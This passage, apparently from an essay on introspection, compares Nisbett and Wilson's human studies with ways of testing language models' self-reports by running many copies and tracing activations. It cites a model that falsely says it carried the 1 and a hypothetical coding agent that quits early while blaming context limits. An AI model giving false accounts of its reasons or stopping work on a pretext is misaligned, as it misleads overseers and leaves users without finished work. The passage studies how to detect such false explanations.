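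Running each copy many times shows how much its behaviour varies by chance, which can't be measured when each person makes only one attempt. Researchers can also take the report and the performance from separate copies, so that asking about tiredness can't affect the work. The results still might not hold for other models.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their studies could not show that people can never report their mental processes. Showing that would have required unusual methods, such as interrupting a process while it was happening. Researchers can stop a model's computation after any token or layer, record the activations and then let it continue. By contrast, researchers were still arguing decades later about which comparison the shoppers had made, and no one can check now.

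Researchers could also use the method applied to the sum on a coding agent that stops early and says it is running out of context. They could trace whether the decision to stop depended on the token count, the length of the conversation or a remark by the user such as "let's finish this today". If removing the remark kept the agent working, while changing the token count made no difference, the agent's explanation would be false, like the model's claim that it carried the 1. But tracing a decision through 150,000 tokens would be far harder than tracing a sum of two numbers, and usually only the developer of a commercial model could do it.
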